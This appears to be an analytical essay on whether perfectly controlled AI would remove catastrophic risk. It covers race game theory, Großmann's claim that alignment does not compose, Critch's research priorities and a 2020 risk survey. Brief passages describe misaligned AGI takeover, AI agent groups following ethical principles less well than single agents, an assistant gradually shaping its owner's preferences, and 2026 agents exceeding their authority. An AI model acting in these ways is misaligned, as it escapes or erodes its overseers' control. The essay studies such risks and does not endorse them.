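Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing to build AGI is in no state's interest. They call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is about as bad morally, and they list five ways AI could cause one:

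1. Misaligned AGI takes over.
2. A person or group uses aligned AGI to dominate the world.
3. A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
4. Rapid changes weaken one part of society after another until they all fail together.
5. People gradually hand power to AI systems that do as they are told, until society no longer responds to human control.

Technical alignment alone removes only the first. The fourth differs from the routes to catastrophe discussed so far because it needs no attacker and no slow transfer of power. Suppose automation causes sudden mass unemployment, tax revenue collapses, and the government cuts the agency that protects the power grid. A cyberattack that the country would once have survived could then be ruinous, even though every AI involved had obeyed its principal.

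The length of the list is a poor guide to how much danger would remain. If the five risks were independent and each had a 5% chance, removing misalignment would reduce the total from 23% to 18.5%. If misalignment instead had a 30% chance and the others 1% each, removing it would reduce the total from 33% to 4%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not estimate these probabilities. They note that the risks may be anti-correlated, because learning that AI is unlikely to take over could make catastrophic misuse more likely. If solving alignment raised the chance of misuse from 1% to 10% in the second example, the total would fall only to 13% instead of 4%.

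Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that aligned AGI may help people deal with the other four risks, and they cite evidence that language models can already improve political deliberation. But they argue that many of the necessary responses are social and that nobody can speed them up at will. Legislators need time to debate a law, and the public can't debate a project that its developers keep secret from competitors. Governments sometimes pass laws within days in an emergency, but a law that gives one office command of the most powerful AI is a poor one to rush.

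Their case against racing also depends partly on alignment being unsolved. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the added risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because even the winner may not gain a decisive advantage.

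Matrix 7: the race after both corrections

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, and they ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not their size. But in this matrix A never does worse by racing, and does better if B races. The case for holding back therefore depends on their further claim that racing makes a rival more likely to race. If B will certainly race when A does, and will race with probability *q* when A holds back, A gets 1 from racing and, on average, 3(1 − *q*) from holding back, so holding back is better if *q* is below two thirds. If perfect control raised the payoff for a joint race back to 2, *q* would have to be below one third, so A would need more influence over its rival.

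### From one obedient AI to a society of them

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that "alignment does not compose", meaning that success at one level of organisation does not guarantee success at the next. Systems that are each aligned may behave badly as a group. Even if researchers align the group, it may still do harm when it interacts with other groups and institutions under changing incentives.

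Some of Großmann's evidence comes from experiments. Shen and colleagues compared single AI agents with organisations of several agents, using models that had learned to follow the written principles in the constitution of Anthropic's Claude. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively but followed the constitution's ethical principles less well. De Marzo and colleagues found that pressure to conform can push a population of agents towards the opposite of the position each would take by default. Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies he cites shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Small faults in individual agents may therefore have caused the groups' failures.

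Perfect control would help more with some of his other examples than with others. Ensign and colleagues studied software that sends police to areas with more recorded crime. Officers record more crime wherever they patrol, so the software, which learns from those records, sends still more officers to the same places. A competent AI would understand this and warn the police chief, so perfect control would largely solve the problem unless the chief preferred the misleading figures.

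A public office overwhelmed by comments is a better example. Suppose an office can read 500 comments a week, which is enough when each takes an evening to write. If 50,000 residents then use AI assistants to write comments in seconds, nobody's comment gets a proper reading. Each assistant has done what its user wanted, and a resident who stayed silent would only lose her small chance of being heard.

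The strongest reply to Großmann is that a group of aligned AIs is sometimes aligned as a whole. A company could put one perfectly controlled AI in charge of all its other systems to stop them from working against the company's wishes. Großmann would answer that the problem then reappears between companies. He is right if the companies have different principals, because the larger group then has no single set of wishes to follow. His argument therefore depends on the conflict between principals that the thought experiment already assumes. Like the proof by Sourbut and colleagues, it shows that a good outcome isn't guaranteed, but not how often things go wrong.

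Another reply is that a superintelligence with good values of its own would solve the remaining problems. That might be true, but it describes an AI aligned to humanity, not one under perfect control.

Großmann also considers the objection that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every harm. He answers that small changes in a complex society can grow in ways nobody foresees, so people can't identify the catastrophic risks in advance. This argument is a good reason to keep monitoring the effects of AI after deployment, but it is weak evidence that obedient AI would cause a catastrophe, because it applies to almost any important technology.

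### How the two problems affect each other

The independence claim fails because competition changes how much control developers achieve. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a race pressures developers to skip precautions. A race also makes safety research less valuable, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain with a simple model by Joe Carlsmith. In Carlsmith's model, a developer has a safety range, the level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached. Tests can show that the frontier is about to leave the safety range, but they prevent harm only if the developer can stop. Much safety research consists of such tests, and a developer that feels unable to stop gets little from them.

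A race also gives researchers less time to learn from each generation of models. Suppose they need 18 months with one generation to learn how to control the next. If a new generation arrives every two years, they keep up. If a race halves the interval to one year, they fall six months short each time. Supporters of racing reply that alignment research needs advanced models, both to study and eventually to do the research, so slowing AI progress would also slow alignment. That may be true of progress per year, but how much researchers learn before each new level of capability matters more for safety.

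Progress on control also affects competition. Critch argued in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) that progress in alignment hastens the deployment of powerful AI and so leaves society less time to agree on treaties about its use. Control may also make it easier for one state to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would give a state such an advantage, partly because the rapid change would make the state more likely to lose control of its AI. Perfect control would remove that obstacle, which would give a state more reason to seek the advantage and its rivals more reason to fear it.

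Engineers settle some questions of use when they design an AI. If they build a military system that refuses illegal orders, they have ruled out some uses before any general makes a decision. They must also decide whose law the system follows, what it does when a court and a president disagree, and who may change its rules. A system that obeys every order gives full authority to whoever commands it, so it isn't neutral either. Engineers also decide whether an AI can bind itself to a treaty or show its orders to inspectors. They can treat all these choices as technical specifications, but each one affects which agreements and abuses are possible later.

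### A possible world or an isolated cause?

If competition and control affect each other, it may be misleading to imagine a world with perfect control and unchanged rivalry. Such a world is logically possible but may be unlikely.

Suppose states are equally likely to race or to cooperate, and that people solve alignment in 20% of races and 80% of cases of cooperation. Suppose also that, once alignment is solved, the chance of catastrophe is 30% if states are racing and 5% if they are cooperating. There are then two ways to calculate the danger that remains:

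| Question | Share of cases with a race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| What if alignment were solved in every case? | 50% | 17.5% |
| What should people expect in the cases where they do solve it? | 20% | 10% |

The thought experiment addresses the first question, because it changes one cause and leaves the others alone, much as researchers in a medical trial give a drug to patients who would not otherwise have taken it. A forecast should use the second, because states are more likely to have cooperated in a world that has solved alignment. The two answers are the same if alignment is so easy that racing states solve it as often as cooperating ones. If solving alignment made cooperating states start to race, the danger would be greater than either figure.

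Großmann doubts that anyone could achieve perfect control. He cites proofs that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property, including alignment. These are worst-case results, as he says, so they don't rule out an obedient AI or even a proof that some carefully restricted system obeys. They make it harder to know that a powerful, open-ended system will always obey. Perfect control is therefore possible, but governments that had it might not know.

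He also argues that alignment has no fixed target, because AI can change the preferences by which people later judge it, which he calls performative target shift. An assistant might gradually lead its owner to want whatever is easiest for it to provide, and she would confirm every order. Requiring a perfectly controlled AI to describe its actions honestly rules out deception, but it doesn't fully rule out this kind of influence. Given enough time, it may become unclear whether the AI is following its principal's wishes or shaping them.

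### What wise use requires

To use an AI wisely, people have to know what is good, want it, and be able to act on it together, and they can fail at any one of these without failing at the other two.

A principal with excellent intentions may be wrong about what is good. *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (a forum post also published as *We won’t solve non-alignment problems by doing research*) lists moral error among the problems that would remain after alignment, along with how to treat animals and how to treat AI systems that might have welfare. An obedient AI could research these questions, but its principal would still have to judge the answers. The post points out that experts can tell Kant's philosophy from an undergraduate's, but that it is much less clear whether they can tell if Kant is better than Hume. People might have the same difficulty judging moral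 arguments by an AI that reasons better than any philosopher.

Principals may also stop wanting what is good, or may never have wanted it. AI researchers worry that a system may behave well in training and badly in new conditions. Wei Dai, who raised the objection about users who don't understand subtle strategies, applies the same worry to people under the name "human safety problems." Human values developed in a world where nobody had an army of obedient machines or faced a superhuman persuader, and they may become corrupted in a world where people do. A perfectly obedient AI would carry out the corrupted wishes as faithfully as the earlier ones.

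Game theory is mainly about the ability to act together. It takes the players' goals as given and predicts what they will do. It can include a player's uncertainty about its rival, but it can't be used to judge whether a player's goals are worth achieving, so two tyrants who agree to divide the world without a war count as having solved their game.

Competition is only part of the problem of using AI wisely. A single world government with perfect control of all AI would have no rivals, but it could still cause a catastrophe through cruelty or error. When a terrorist asks an AI for a pathogen, the problem is mainly the terrorist's bad aims, whereas two states in a prisoner's dilemma can reach a bad outcome even if both have decent aims.

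However, better motives can change the game. Suppose the numbers in Matrix 1 cover only each state's own gains, without any concern for its neighbour. If A counts each point of B's gain as *w* points of its own, then against a restrained rival it gets 3 + 3*w* from restraint and 4 from deploying. Against a rival that deploys, it gets 4*w* from restraint and 1 + *w* from deploying. Restraint is better in both cases once *w* exceeds one third. Two governments that cared even half as much about each other's citizens as about their own would therefore face no dilemma, provided they agreed on what counted as a gain.

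### Where researchers should put their effort

Supporters of putting alignment first argue that solving it would remove most of the danger and make the rest easier to handle. In the debate over Critch's production web, one participant said that methods for making an AI try to help its user, without lying or killing, would eliminate a large majority of the risk. He also thought, as Kosoy did, that aligned systems could do the research on cooperation. Christiano considered alignment the easiest place to make progress, and expected that preserving human values would require little sacrifice once it was solved.

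Critch reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He scored existing research areas by how much they help prevent human extinction and how neglected they are, and called the scores entirely subjective.

| Research area | What it studies | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Inferring what people want | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training AI systems that interact | 2/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
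| Interpretability | Making an AI's reasoning understandable | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Computational social choice | Using algorithms to make group decisions | 7/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Accountability | Holding the makers and users of AI to account | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

Preference learning scores low because companies need it to sell products and will pay for it anyway. According to the introduction to Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch thought existential risk would most likely come from side effects of competition among many AI systems and their owners, which industry has little incentive to prevent. In the later debate, he said he would reconsider if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what they want.

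Research on cooperation doesn't always score higher than research on control. Multi-agent research gets only 2 because companies could use it to deploy fleets of fast machines, and because machines that cooperate well might shut people out. Interpretability, which researchers usually count as alignment work, gets 8 partly because institutions that understand each other's AI can cooperate more easily. Critch also wants researchers to show that safeguards are feasible before legislators demand them. A company can more easily dismiss a rule as impossible when the method it requires is still ten years away.

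The events of 2026 give both sides some support. Critch would expect a company that needs reliable products to move engineers to safety work, as Anthropic did, but companies' AI agents still exceeded their authority. A company profits from making an AI reliable enough to sell, and a government may need far more reliability than that before giving an AI command of weapons.

Suppose a good future requires both solving alignment and using aligned AI wisely. If the chance of solving alignment is 90%, and the chance of using AI wisely once it is aligned is 30%, then the chance of a good future is 27%.

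| Effect of the extra research | Alignment | Wise use | Good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Improves alignment only | 91% | 30% | 27.3% |
| Improves wise use only | 90% | 31% | 27.9% |
| Improves alignment, and the aligned AI helps people use it wisely | 91% | 31% | 28.2% |
| Improves alignment, but speeds up deployment | 91% | 29% | 26.4% |

A percentage point of progress is worth more on the less likely solution, so the second and third results would swap places if alignment had the 30% chance. The last two rows show the disagreement about how the problems interact. Kosoy expects aligned AI to help people cooperate, while Critch fears that alignment research will lead to deployment before society is ready. Critch also thinks it is a terrible idea to leave questions about collective decisions to future AI, because people would no longer be able to check whether its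 answers were reasonable. Perfect control would make the answers honest, but rival principals would still have to agree on whose AI to ask.

Research may not be enough for either side. The forum post on post-alignment problems notes that AI companies would have to adopt any useful ideas, and may not if those ideas require a very different way of training. It concludes that pausing AI is the best answer to these problems, although its author doubts a pause is achievable. Großmann wants governments and developers to strengthen institutions now, because waiting for a solution to alignment that may never come would delay measures that are already needed.

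### How researchers divided the risk in 2020

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance which kinds of catastrophe they considered most likely, and published the results in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They sent the survey to 135 people in August 2020 and received 75 replies. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among six possibilities:

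- A single hostile superintelligence quickly takes over.
- Several AI systems that training has accidentally taught to seek influence disempower people.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about.
- Developments in AI worsen a war between people.
- Somebody misuses AI deliberately.
- Something else happens.

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "something else" it was 20%. The median respondent gave the first three scenarios, which all involve misaligned AI, a total of 50%. So even in a field that had mostly written about misalignment, the typical respondent thought about half the risk came from other scenarios.

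The researchers disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one gave a probability of 70% or more, and the median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey report advises readers to treat the results with caution, partly because the scenarios may overlap. For example, a war could begin after one country misused its AI.

The answers do not show that solving alignment would halve the risk. Respondents were told to assume a catastrophe and divide the probability among its possible causes, so someone who thought a catastrophe had a one-in-a-thousand chance could give the same answers as someone who thought it nearly certain. Nobody asked them how likely war or misuse would become if every AI obeyed its principal. Their answers also predate the AI agents and international rivalry of 2026, so they are better evidence of how the field once saw the problem than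 of how large each risk is now.
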